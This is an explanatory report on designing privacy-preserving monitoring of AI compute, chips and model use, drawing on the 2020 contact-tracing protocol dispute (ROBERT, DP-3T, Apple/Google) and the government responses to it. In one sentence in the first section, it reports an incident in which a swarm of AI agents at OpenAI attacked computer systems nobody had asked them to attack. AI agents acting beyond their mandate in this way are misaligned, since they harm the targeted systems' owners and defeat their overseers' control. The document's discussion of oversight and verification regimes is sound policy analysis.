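# Privacy-preserving monitoring of AI compute and model use: lessons from the contact tracing dispute

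## The contact tracing dispute and the problem of monitoring AI

Privacy-preserving monitoring means collecting the information a public task requires while learning as little else as possible about the people, companies or states being monitored. Governments, cryptographers, Apple and Google argued over how to do this in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when phones seemed able to record who had been near whom. Governments and AI companies now face related choices about monitoring the chips that run AI systems, the customers who rent those chips and the people who use the models. One difficulty in both cases is that a record detailed enough for the intended task can usually be used for other tasks.

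### The dispute of 2020

Contact tracing means finding the people whom an infected person has recently met and warning them, so that they can stay at home before they infect others. Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues (2021), in *Covid-19 and tracing methodologies*, trace the practice back more than 500 years, to Italian doctors looking for the first case of syphilis. Health workers traditionally do it by interview. For COVID-19, they typically asked about anyone who had spent more than 15 minutes within two metres of the patient over the previous 14 days. These interviews took time and relied on the patient's memory, and patients could not name strangers they had been near. An app could work faster and without relying on memory. Phones would exchange short codes over Bluetooth and record the ones they received. If an owner later tested positive, the system would warn the owners of phones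 that had been close by. Most European designers preferred Bluetooth to GPS because it can show that two phones were near each other without showing where they were. Supporters hoped that governments could isolate the people at risk and lift the general lockdowns.

On 1 April 2020, according to Reuters' *Europe to launch coronavirus contact tracing app initiative* (2020), 130 researchers from eight countries launched a joint project, Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (PEPP-PT). Within three weeks it had split over whether to use a centralised design, in which a central server receives the contact records and decides who is at risk, or a decentralised one, in which the records stay on the phone and the phone works out the risk. Hans-Christian Boos, PEPP-PT's founder, wanted each country to be able to choose. Supporters of the decentralised design, among them researchers at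 universities in Lausanne and Leuven, left to work on their own protocol, Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (DP-3T). One of them, the digital rights lecturer Michael Veale, told Meyer (2020), in *Controversy around privacy splits Europe's push to build COVID-19 contact-tracing apps*, that the central server left "a huge scope of function creep", meaning the use of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. About 300 scientists then signed the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020), warning that a state, company or hacker with access to the "social graph" of who had met whom could spy on people's lives. Apple (2020) had already announced, on 10 April, a joint plan with Google to release an interface for health authorities' apps in May and later build tracing into the phones' operating systems for users who opted in. Gurman (2020) reported in *Apple, Google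 bring coronavirus contact-tracing to 3 billion people* that the system could reach about a third of the world's population. Both companies favoured the decentralised design, and Germany, which had first planned a central server, switched to it before the end of the month.

### What people want to monitor in AI

Training and running an AI model both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. In inference, someone runs the finished model to get an answer. Engineers often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point.

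Regulators have so far concentrated on large training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would take less than twelve days. A run of this size is therefore expensive and hard to hide in an ordinary office, which is much of the reason regulators focus on it. The United States set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, in an executive order that the government has since revoked.

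Some of the people who build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, also want outsiders to check on training. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. They want a joint effort because a company or country that slows down alone expects its rivals to overtake it. A collective slowdown therefore needs a way for each party to verify that the others are keeping to it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts have in mind something like nuclear arms control. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives two further reasons in *We Must Pace the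 Frontier*. He thinks that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he points to an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His first proposal is to place outside evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks.

Many developers rent the chips they train on from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, which run large data centres and sell the use of them over the internet. The US Commerce Department wants to control this rented compute because a customer who may not buy an advanced chip can get around export law by logging in to one in a third country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), gave that reason for a new rule in November 2026. The rule includes a licence requirement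 for data centres that supply significant compute to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a broader role for cloud providers. They argue that rules that depend on AI companies' reports about themselves are weak, because the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. A cloud provider stands between the developer and the regulator and could keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal includes a know-your-customer (KYC) duty to establish who a customer is and watch for suspicious use. This duty comes from banking, where it is used to prevent money laundering, and airlines similarly check passengers' identities for security.

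Concern about the location of the chips themselves comes mainly from the US Congress. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act want to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China, and the bill would require exported chips to have some mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill in November 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the bill and has called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a chip designer that belongs to the association, privately told one of the sponsors that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

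AI companies have a commercial reason, besides any legal one, to know who uses their models. A rival can send a model a very large number of questions and train a cheaper model on the answers, which is called distillation. Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and a company can hardly stop it without being able to tell when hundreds of accounts belong to one customer. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are harder for model use than for rented compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) contrasts the large, identifiable customers who commit to long training jobs with the large volume of small requests, often generated by other programs, that reach a model in use.

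Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names cyberattacks and biological weapons as the misuses that a developer's safeguards must prevent, and one such safeguard is to monitor what users ask for. A technical argument for monitoring inference as well as training is that a model can get better answers by working longer on each question or by trying many times. Ansari describes how a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference, which would put the second model well below both the European and the former American thresholds. But monitoring inference is much more intrusive, because a log of queries can contain people's medical worries, while a count of training FLOP reveals nothing about any member of the public. The log also exists only if the queries pass through a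 company's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement, so the developer has no queries to monitor.

### Keys, hashes and signatures

Most schemes meant to combine monitoring with privacy rely on a few tools from cryptography. An encryption key is a long number used to scramble a message or make a scrambled message readable again. The message is unreadable without the right key, so an argument about who may read data is often an argument about who holds the key.

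A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can in practice work out the file from the hash. This allows a company to commit to a record without showing it. The company could give an inspector the hash of its training log today and produce the log only if a dispute arises. The inspector would then compute the log's hash and compare it with the original to see whether anyone had altered the log in the meantime. The hash would not show that the log was true when the company wrote it.

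A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The owner signs messages with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the private key signed the message and that the message has not changed since. If a manufacturer sealed a private key inside a chip, the chip could sign its replies, and a distant server could verify which chip had answered. Signatures have a limit similar to that of hashes. They prove where a message came from, but a thief who extracts the key can sign as well as its owner.

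### Three things called privacy

In 2020 nearly everyone who spoke of privacy meant the privacy of individuals: whom a person had met, and whether that person was ill. European data protection law covers any information about an identifiable natural person. Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that it covered even the decentralised Bluetooth apps, because someone might be able to link the codes to the phones' owners. In AI, the closest equivalents are the text people type into a model and the identity documents they might have to show to use it.

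Companies also use the word "privacy" for their commercial secrets. A developer wants to keep its model's parameters, training data and methods from competitors, and a cloud provider that inspected every job closely would see much of this, though it may not need to look that closely. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can probably tell training from inference, and estimate how much compute a job has used, from billing records and basic technical data that they mostly already have. Answering more detailed questions, such as what kind of data the model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, currently requires access to the customer's code and data. Data protection law is little help to the developer because a company is not a natural person, so it has to rely on contracts and trade secret law.

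An agreement between governments to slow AI development would require each to let the others check its large data centres in some way. These checks could expose security secrets, because an inspector who counts the chips in a building also learns something about the military and intelligence work it could support. Suspicion about monitoring also affects trade. Heim and colleagues expect that American oversight of cloud providers could make it harder for those providers to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies.

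A single record can involve all of these interests. If an engineer at a defence contractor pastes part of a design into an AI model, the log of that query holds personal data about the engineer, a trade secret of the contractor and possibly a military secret. Removing the engineer's name from the log protects the engineer but leaves the design exposed.

### Five questions to ask of any design

Researchers at MIT built a public spreadsheet to compare the contact tracing apps of 2020 consistently. According to SCL's *The MIT Contact Tracing App Database* (2020), it recorded whether each app was voluntary, whether use of the data was limited, whether the data would be destroyed after a time, whether the app collected as little as possible, and whether the effort was transparent. These are good criteria, and the spreadsheet also noted which apps used the Apple and Google system, but the criteria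 leave out who controls the equipment. A list that also works for AI needs to include that.

1. What does the system collect? Under the principles of the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing*, an app had to be incapable of collecting more than its purpose required, which is a stricter demand than a promise not to. For rented compute, the possible answers run from a monthly total of chip-hours to the customer's full code. How long anyone keeps the data belongs under this heading too.

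2. Who can see it? The answer has to include people who might gain access later, through a court order, a theft or a change in the law. Veale's complaint about PEPP-PT was of this sort. The central server would know the identities behind the codes, and its supporters had to assume that whoever ran it would always respect fundamental rights.

3. Who must take part? Apple and Google made their system opt-in, and the signatories of the joint statement insisted on consent. But a voluntary system needs volunteers, and Christophe Fraser, an Oxford epidemiologist in the PEPP-PT project, thought that at least 60% of the population would have to install an app for it to work as intended. AI monitoring can be compulsory within one country and still miss its target, because developers can move their work to a country with laxer rules.

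4. Who controls the equipment? In 2020 the phones belonged to the public, but Apple and Google wrote the operating systems. In AI, the owner of the data centre may be a neutral landlord, a close partner of the developer or the developer itself. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced work takes place at or with the largest cloud companies, so a scheme that appoints the cloud provider as the watchman may in some cases be asking a company to watch itself.

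5. How can anyone check that everyone keeps the rules? This applies to the people doing the monitoring as well as to those under it. Veale and others objected that PEPP-PT had not opened its code to inspection, and the answers in the MIT spreadsheet were self-reported. The Chip Security Act would allow several kinds of evidence about a chip's location, including inspections of the site, statements by the company and timed signals from the chip, and these differ greatly in how easily a dishonest owner could defeat them. Rehman points out that even an inspection proves little if the owner knows the date in advance and can move the chips. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing AI at the inference stage and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and wants to cheat.

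## Centralised and decentralised contact tracing: what each server could learn

In all the rival designs of 2020, phones exchanged short Bluetooth codes, called identifiers, and relied on a central server to pass on warnings. The designs differed mainly in what an infected person's phone uploaded. Suppose two strangers, Anna and Ben, sit side by side on a train for half an hour, and Anna tests positive two days later. In a centralised design, Anna's phone sends the server the identifiers it received, including Ben's, and the server works out that Ben is at risk. In a decentralised design, Anna's phone sends the server the keys that generated its own identifiers, and Ben's phone looks for those identifiers among the ones it received.

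### ROBERT

The leading centralised protocol was ROBERT (ROBust and privacy-presERving proximity Tracing). Inria, the French national research institute for computing, wrote it with Fraunhofer AISEC, a German computer security institute, and published it in April 2020 as a candidate for PEPP-PT. The official French app, StopCovid, used it from 2 June. *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* (Morio, Esiyok et al., 2022) reconstructs the French version from the specification and the published source code. That version worked in five steps.

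1. The phone registers with the central server, which assigns it a permanent identifier and sets up keys for it. The permanent identifier is a pseudonym, and the operator may not store a name or telephone number with it.

2. The server generates a batch of temporary identifiers and sends them to the phone. Each one looks random, but the server holds a secret key that turns it back into the permanent identifier.

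3. The phone broadcasts one temporary identifier at a time, typically for 15 minutes, and stores the ones it receives from other phones.

4. After a positive test, the health authority gives the user an authorisation code, which stops healthy people from raising false alarms. The phone then uploads all the identifiers it received while its owner was contagious. It does not upload its own.

5. The server decrypts the uploaded identifiers and updates a risk score for each permanent identifier. Every phone regularly asks the server whether its own score has passed the threshold. The server answers yes or no and gives no reason.

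The German version of PEPP-PT, called NTK, was similar, except that the server sent out the warnings itself. To do this, it stored a phone number with each pseudonym, according to *Centralized or Decentralized?*, a comparison by Vaudenay (2020), a cryptographer at the technical university in Lausanne.

ROBERT's designers also wanted to hide Anna's identity from the server. Her phone was to send each identifier separately through an anonymous channel, so that the operator could not tell that they all came from one person. If this worked, the operator would learn that the phone with Ben's pseudonym had been near somebody infected, but not that this person was Anna or which other people had been near her.

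### DP-3T

Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, set out three versions of DP-3T. In the simplest, which they called the low-cost design, the phone picks a random secret number, or seed, on the first day. Every day after that it computes a new seed by hashing the old one:

SK(t) = H(SK(t − 1))

Here SK(t) is the seed for day t and H is a hash function. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so someone with Tuesday's seed can compute Wednesday's but not Monday's. The phone then expands the day's seed into a long string of random-looking data and cuts it into 16-byte pieces, which are the day's identifiers. If each identifier is used for 15 minutes, the phone needs 96 a day. It broadcasts them in random order. Users don't register, and the server has no part in making the identifiers.

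If Anna tests positive and agrees to warn others, her phone uploads the seed for the first day she was contagious, and the date. The phone then switches to a new random seed, because anyone could use the published one to recognise her later broadcasts. The server publishes Anna's seed along with those of other infected users. Ben's phone downloads the list, recomputes the identifiers and compares them with the ones it stored on the train. It ignores any identifier it received after the seed became public, because a prankster could have computed and broadcast it. It uses the strength and number of the matching signals to estimate how long and how closely Ben was exposed. If the result is above the health authority's threshold, the phone warns Ben without the server's operator finding out.

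Uploading a single seed takes only about 36 bytes per patient, but it lets anyone see that all of Anna's identifiers over several days came from the same phone. The "unlinkable" design avoids this by using a separate random seed for every identifier. The server publishes only hashes of the identifiers, stored in a data structure called a Cuckoo filter. A phone can check whether the filter contains an identifier it has already received, but nobody can easily read the identifiers out of it. Anna can also leave out periods she wants to keep private, such as Friday night. For five contagious days, this design needs 2,880 bytes per patient, eighty times as much as the single seed. On the day Germany's new cases peaked at 6,294, every phone would have had to download about 17 megabytes.

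The third design is a compromise in which the phone picks a new seed every few hours. Troncoso and colleagues recommended two or four hours, and noted that Apple and Google had in effect chosen the same design with a new seed each day.

### The Apple and Google system

Apple and Google first called their system contact tracing and renamed it exposure notification in late April 2020. Under their joint *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020), each phone generates a random 16-byte key every 24 hours. The keys are independent, so one day's key cannot be used to compute the next day's. The phone makes an identifier for each ten-minute interval of the day by encrypting the interval's number with a second key derived from the daily key. It broadcasts the identifier with four bytes of encrypted data, including the transmission power, which helps the receiving phone estimate the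 distance between them.

A user who tests positive can agree to upload the daily keys for the days when they might have infected others. The server pools these with other users' keys and publishes them. Every other phone downloads the keys, derives 144 identifiers from each and looks for matches among the identifiers it has received. It accepts a match if it received the identifier within two hours of when it was due.

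Suppose that 1,000 infected users each upload 14 daily keys:

1,000 users × 14 keys = 14,000 keys

14,000 keys × 144 identifiers = 2,016,000 identifiers

The keys take up only 224,000 bytes, while the full list of identifiers would take up about 32 million, so the server sends out the keys and the phones derive the identifiers from them. Two phones are also extremely unlikely to produce the same identifier by accident. Troncoso and colleagues thought 140,000 received identifiers in 14 days was a very conservative estimate for one phone. Even then, the chance of an accidental match with any of the 2,016,000 identifiers derived from the keys would be less than one in 10^27.

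The specification supports these parameters, with two qualifications. First, a phone stores 14 keys for a 14-day period, but Google mentions 14 days only as an example of how much an infected user might upload. If each user had been contagious for five days, the total would fall to 5,000 keys and 720,000 identifiers. Second, 144 is the number of identifiers that other phones derive from each daily key, which is more than the infected user's phone broadcasts. According to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020), a phone changes its identifier about every 15 minutes, at irregular times, so it broadcasts roughly 96 a day, or about 1.34 million over 14 days for the 1,000 users. The receiving phones do not know which intervals the sender skipped, so they have to derive all 144.

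### What each party could find out

Vaudenay and the DP-3T team mostly agreed about what each design leaked and to whom, though they disagreed sharply about which leaks mattered most. The table shows the low-cost version of DP-3T.

| | ROBERT | DP-3T | Apple and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's operator | A pseudonym for every user; which pseudonyms were near an infected person, and when; who met whom, if the operator can link the uploads | Infected users' seeds, and their network addresses if the server logs them; no contacts | Infected users' daily keys, and their network addresses if the server logs them; no contacts |
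| Other users | That they were near an infected person; who it was, if they set up an account and use it near only one person | That they were near an infected person; with a modified app, exactly when, and which encounters involved the same person | As for DP-3T, but the keys link encounters only within a single day |
| Eavesdropper with Bluetooth receivers | Identifiers that mean nothing without the server's key | Which receivers an infected user passed while contagious, once the seed is public | Which receivers an infected user passed on each day, once the keys are public |
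| Health authority | Who tested positive; which users get in touch after a warning; everything the server holds, if the authority runs it | Who tested positive; which users get in touch after a warning | Who tested positive; which users get in touch after a warning |

The row for eavesdroppers assumes that the phone's Bluetooth works as it should. A phone also broadcasts a Bluetooth address, and if this stays the same when the identifier changes, anyone listening can link the old identifier to the new one. Google therefore required phones to change both at once. NIST's *CVE-2020-13702*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, records a report that test versions up to 29 May 2020 did not do this reliably, which would have let the owner of a network of receivers follow individual phones. *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Bogdanov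 and colleagues, 2022), a later account of how the apps fared, adds that many phones did not support changing addresses at all. This weakness affected the centralised apps just as much.

### The objection to a central server

The scientists' joint statement of April 2020 focused on the social graph and said that authorities should reject "without further discussion" any system that let someone reconstruct such information about the population. It named four projects as privacy-preserving, all of them decentralised: DP-3T, the TCN Coalition and two separate American projects called PACT. But none of its four principles mentioned decentralisation. They called for minimal data collection, for consent, for apps that were fully open to inspection and ended with the crisis, and for developers to choose the most privacy-preserving option available. Vaudenay, who reprints the principles, points out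 that supporters of DP-3T could read the statement as endorsing their design only by combining this last demand with claims elsewhere in it.

The worry about the graph was justified if the server's operator broke the rules. Suppose the 1,000 infected users in the example above had each been near 50 other people with the app. Under ROBERT the server would receive records of 50,000 encounters, and under DP-3T or the Apple and Google system it would receive none. The records would carry pseudonyms, but Troncoso and colleagues warned that pseudonyms give little protection in a graph. Someone who already has part of the same network with names attached, for example from other data about who knows whom, can match the patterns of connections and fill in the names. They also thought the operator could work out which contacts belonged together despite ROBERT's anonymous uploads.

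Vaudenay thought the accusation "utterly exaggerated" because the contacts would go to the server, not the public, and would exclude anyone who had never been near an infected user who reported. If the anonymous channel worked, the operator would get only a list of pseudonyms at risk. Even an operator who could watch the whole communication network would recover only the links between people who reported and the people they had met, though Vaudenay conceded that this was "scary enough". Both sides accept that the operator of ROBERT could obtain part of the social graph by cheating, but they disagree about how hard it would be and how much of the graph the operator would obtain.

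The server's secret key, which the decentralised systems did not have, was a more serious weakness because it affected people who had never met anyone infected. Anyone with the key could place Bluetooth receivers around a city and recognise the same user at each one. If the operator had also secretly recorded names at registration, the receivers would show where named people went. Vaudenay called this the major problem of centralised systems. He thought the attack would be very difficult but disastrous if it succeeded, and that the protections against it were mostly legal. The operator could reduce the damage by changing the key regularly, keeping it in special hardware or splitting it among several organisations, but none of this would help if the authorities were corrupt.

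### The objection to publishing keys

Vaudenay published an analysis of DP-3T on 8 April, a week after PEPP-PT launched and before any centralised specification was available. He argued then, and again in May, that decentralisation created new risks for people who tested positive. A decentralised server gives infected users' keys to anyone who requests them, whereas a centralised server does not share the reports it receives.

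In one of his examples, a hotel puts a Bluetooth receiver at the reception desk and stores the identifiers it picks up next to the names of the guests checking in. It downloads the published keys every day to find out which guests have tested positive, and it could sell this information to an insurer. Nobody would notice, because the hotel only listens to public broadcasts and reads a public list. A shop could do the same with its discount cards, and a local authority could connect a receiver to its security cameras. A programmer had already built a working demonstration of the camera version. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), a survey of the proposals, also concluded that DP-3T leaked too much unnecessary information about infected users to the public.

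Under DP-3T, the phone could also become evidence, because it kept its seeds for two weeks in case it had to upload them. A ROBERT phone deleted each of its identifiers after broadcasting it. If a receiver at the scene of a burglary had picked up a DP-3T identifier, the police could search the suspects' phones for the seed that produced it. A jealous husband or wife could search a partner's phone in the same way.

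The DP-3T team replied that some of this was unavoidable. Any system that warns people tells them that somebody they met has tested positive, and a person who has met only one other person will know who it was. Bonnetain, Canteaut and colleagues (2020), several of whom worked at Inria, made the same point against every kind of contact tracing app in *Le traçage anonyme, dangereux oxymore*, using 15 simple scenarios. In one, an employer uses the app to find out whether a job candidate has fallen ill since the interview. To do this under ROBERT, the employer would need a separate account that had been near nobody but the candidate. Vaudenay notes that ROBERT also closed an account once it had received a warning, so a snoop with a hundred false accounts could identify at most a hundred infected people. Under the decentralised design, a hotel with one receiver and the published keys would have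 no such limit. The risk exists in both designs, but decentralisation made it much easier to exploit on a large scale.

Troncoso and colleagues acknowledged that a modified app could reveal the time of an encounter without false accounts. They argued that infected people would usually tell their friends and family anyway, and that a snoop could not find the names of strangers in the street. That leaves a risk for people whom the snoop meets regularly, such as a supermarket cashier or other passengers on the same bus. The argument about strangers also does not cover the hotel example, because guests give their names at the desk.

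They also proposed a technical defence: splitting each identifier into many pieces and broadcasting them one by one, so that a receiver would need a minimum number of pieces to reconstruct it. With suitable settings, a phone within five metres would reconstruct the identifier within five minutes more than 99.9% of the time, while an eavesdropper with ordinary equipment 16 metres away would succeed less than 1% of the time. The defence would work better against a photographer with an antenna across the street than against a hotel, whose guests stand at the desk for several minutes. It would probably have required changes to the phones' Bluetooth chips, which nobody could make in the middle of a pandemic.

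Vaudenay also expected a centralised system to receive more reports. He reasoned that people who refused a centralised app over privacy might install a decentralised one, but after a positive test they would not upload their keys because anyone could then identify them, so their participation would help nobody else. He also thought that some users who were willing to report to a closed server would be unwilling to report to a public one. His argument depends on users who understand both protocols and act on that understanding, and he offered no data on whether such users existed.

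### Inria's complaint about the labels

Inria rejected the distinction between centralised and decentralised systems. In *« Contact tracing »*, an explanation of ROBERT, its chief executive pointed out that every serious proposal had both a central server and phones that exchanged identifiers with each other, so he considered them all centralised and decentralised (Sportisse, 2020). He thought people used the word "centralised" deliberately to suggest a state that wanted to track its citizens. He called the rival approach a decentralised centralisation, since every phone in the country would receive a list of the identifiers of everyone who had tested positive. ROBERT kept that information off both the phones and the server. The server stored the identifiers of people who had been near an infected person, but no record of who was infected.

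He also asked who was more likely to attack the system, a democratic state or a hacker, perhaps not even a very skilled one. Much of the disagreement came from different answers to this question. The official summary of *ROBERT* promises protection against "honest-but-curious" authorities, a cryptographic term for those who follow the protocol but read all the data they handle. DP-3T's designers wanted to protect users' privacy even if someone seized or took over the server. *Pandemic Contact Tracing Apps* (2020), a comparison by Fraunhofer AISEC, found that the protocols assumed "fundamentally different" adversaries. France's Académie des sciences (2020) noted in a footnote that access to ROBERT's server gives information about the social graph of infected people, while DP-3T makes it easier for outsiders to find out who is infected.

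Sportisse was right that the labels obscure this second problem, and that a reader could easily take "decentralised" to mean there was no server. But he went too far when he wrote that nobody, not even the state, could access the list of social interactions. That was true only while the operator followed the protocol and the anonymous channel worked. His argument about control was stronger. Under ROBERT, a public health authority could adjust the risk calculation as doctors learned more about the virus, whereas the Apple and Google system left many of these decisions to two private companies.

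Inria and Fraunhofer also favoured a central server because they believed that fully decentralised systems would have trouble withstanding malicious users. Morio and colleagues tested part of this belief by building mathematical models of ROBERT, DP-3T and Corona-Warn-App, the German app based on the Apple and Google system. They used a program called Tamarin to search the models for every way to cause a false warning. They found 27 patterns of attack and concluded that ROBERT was more vulnerable to attacks that alarm many people at once.

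The number of people a group of pranksters can send warnings to depends on what infected users upload. Under ROBERT, if one member tests positive, the group can pool all the identifiers its members have received and upload them together, which warns everyone who has met any member. Under DP-3T in its strictest form, only people who met the infected member get a warning. The German app fell in between, because the group could upload the keys of whichever member had met the most people. An attacker who took over ROBERT's server could also send a warning to any phone directly, while one who took over a decentralised server would still need Bluetooth contact with the victims' phones.

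Vaudenay found one advantage for ROBERT. In the decentralised design, published keys make it possible to prove that an identifier belonged to an infected person, so criminals could run a market in such identifiers with automatic payment. A student who wanted to cancel an exam could buy some and broadcast them near the professor's phone to trigger a false alarm. Under ROBERT, a buyer would have no simple way to check that the identifiers came from an infected person. Both designs were open to false alarms, but the formal analysis gives little support to the idea that a central server made the system more robust.

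Inria's own researchers soon proposed moving more of the work to the phones with DESIRE, a successor to ROBERT (Castelluccia, Bielova and colleagues, 2020). When two phones meet, they combine their broadcasts into a secret token for that encounter. An infected user uploads a form of these tokens, and the server still calculates the risk. Because the phones generate the tokens, the server has no master key that would let it recognise people in the street. Infected users' keys do not become public either. Troncoso and colleagues agreed that DESIRE removed the danger of the server tracking people, but thought the anonymous uploads it relied on to hide the social graph would be difficult to achieve in practice.

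### What stayed on the phone

Before a positive test, all of these designs kept a phone's record of received identifiers on the phone. ROBERT was already centralised in another respect, because its server had generated every identifier and could recognise any of them. After a positive test, ROBERT also sent the infected person's contact record to the server. The upload required Anna's consent but not Ben's, although the information in it was largely about him. Rules and an anonymous channel prevented the operator from linking Ben's pseudonym to his name or to Anna, but a determined operator might get around both.

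In DP-3T and the Apple and Google system, the server never received contact records, so neither a court order nor a theft could extract them from it. Infected users uploaded only their own keys, which the server then sent to everybody. The server therefore still received data about infected people. Troncoso and colleagues recount that European lawyers classed the uploaded keys as pseudonymous personal data, which delayed plans to exchange them between countries.

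The identity of the person uploading the keys had weaker protection than the contacts. A phone reveals its network address when it connects to the server to upload them. An internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi network could also see the connection and guess that the user had tested positive. The designers made phones send dummy uploads at other times to hide the real ones. Most of the apps relied on the server's operator not to log the addresses alongside the keys. This was hard to guarantee, because large services run on equipment such as firewalls and load balancers (which share out traffic among several machines), and this equipment can keep logs that the app's developers do not control. Anna's name was safe from the operator only if everyone had configured the logs correctly. The server held no record of her meeting with Ben, and both phones would delete theirs after 14 days.

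## Governments against Apple and Google: who controlled the phones

Whichever design a government chose, its app had to run on operating systems controlled by Apple and Google. Chatham House, a London policy institute, put the combined share of iOS and Android at 99.75% of the world market. In spring 2020, several governments that wanted a central server found that their apps would not work properly on iPhones without Apple's help, which Apple refused to give.

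### Background Bluetooth

A contact tracing app has to send and receive Bluetooth signals all day, even while the phone is locked. iPhones normally restricted Bluetooth for any app that was not open on the screen. Michael Veale of the DP-3T team explains in an essay for *Data Justice and COVID-19* (Taylor, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) that Apple did this to stop companies from secretly tracking people. Apps modelled on Singapore's TraceTogether, an early centralised app, worked on an iPhone only if the owner carried the phone unlocked, with the app open on the screen, which Veale thinks severely reduced participation.

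Exposure notification lifted the restriction on using Bluetooth in the background for apps that came from a national health authority and used the companies' new interface, a set of functions in the operating system that an app can call. The interface did not give the app a list of the identifiers the phone had received, which a centralised app needs to upload. On an iPhone, a health authority therefore had to choose between reliable Bluetooth and a central record of contacts.

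Veale writes that the companies left this function out on purpose. The explanation he calls PR-friendly is that they were building one system for every country, including those with almost no legal protection for privacy. If the only obstacle had been an app store rule, a government could have pressed the companies to waive it. Changing how an operating system handles its sensors takes much longer, so leaving the function out made it harder for the companies to give in to such pressure.

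Google was less strict than Apple. According to The Conversation, Google did not restrict background Bluetooth in the same way, and Android owners could install apps from outside Google's store, while iPhone owners could use only Apple's. Both companies defended the decentralised design, but it was Apple's restriction that governments could not get around.

### Germany, Britain and France

Germany gave up its central server in April, before the companies had released the interface, so it cannot have chosen by testing the two systems against each other. Accounts differ on why it switched. Chatham House lists Germany with Italy, Denmark and Singapore among the countries that switched after Apple refused to change its position. Sharon (2020), in *Blind-sided by privacy*, gives more credit to the public debate that DP-3T had started. The two pressures came at almost the same time. The European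 Parliament called for decentralised apps on 17 April, a week after the companies announced their plan. Germany's switch then put pressure on its neighbours, because the two kinds of app were largely incompatible and governments wanted apps that would work across borders once they reopened.

The British government held out longer. NHSX, the digital unit of the health service in England, had begun work on its app in early March, a month before the companies' announcement. It wanted the app both to advise people whether to isolate and to supply data to health service planners and epidemiologists. Tests were scarce, so the first version was to send warnings when users reported symptoms, without waiting for a laboratory result. This would have made false reports easy, and NHSX wanted a central server partly to experiment with ways of detecting them.

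Matthew Gould, the head of NHSX at the time, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that the trial of the centralised app on the Isle of Wight began on 4 May (Gould, 2025, *Witness Statement of Matthew Gould*). Two days later NHSX set up a second team to build a version on the Apple and Google system, and it received the companies' software on 9 May. By the end of the month it was testing both versions. Gould says the island trial was meant to show how people used the app, while separate tests in controlled conditions measured whether phones detected each other.

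In these tests, the centralised app detected 4% of contacts on iPhones and 75% on Android phones, while the Apple and Google version detected 99% on both, according to The Independent. The Conversation qualifies the 4% figure, describing it as the share of iPhones that the app could recognise "in some circumstances". But about half of British smartphone users had iPhones, so an app that often failed to detect them could not have traced contacts across the country.

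The British app was better than Apple and Google's system at estimating how far away a phone was, which is harder than detecting it. The app used the model of each phone to improve its estimates, and the companies' interface did not let apps share that information. On 18 June, the health secretary told the public that "as it stands, our app won't work, because Apple won't change their system" (Hancock (2020), in *Health and Social Care Secretary's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*), but added that the companies' system could not measure distance well enough. The UK government conceded in *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced*, published the same day, that the companies' system was not yet a viable solution. It chose that system anyway and offered Apple and Google its own work on estimating distance.

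By then the first app had cost about £11.8 million. Its replacement reached the public on 24 September, under a new manager. In *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (2025), Thompson recalls that members of the original team told England's deputy chief medical officer in August that they had solved the technical problems. He forwarded the message to his superior and carried on with the new app.

Gould says the choice was based on accuracy and that privacy was secondary. Thompson puts more weight on privacy, and mentions a letter of 5 June in which the data protection regulator raised concerns that NHSX had not fully dealt with. One problem was that users could not get a copy of the data held about them. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the British app failed on iPhones because of a restriction that Apple had introduced for privacy and then kept for centralised apps.

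France also tried to negotiate. Its officials asked the companies for a way around the restriction, but Sharon reports that the companies said they would work only with decentralised technology. French politicians called this an attack on the country's sovereignty, and newspapers portrayed France as caring less about privacy than Apple and Google did. In June, France launched StopCovid with the central server design its researchers preferred. The app could not use Bluetooth in the background on iPhones, the same handicap that led Britain to give up.

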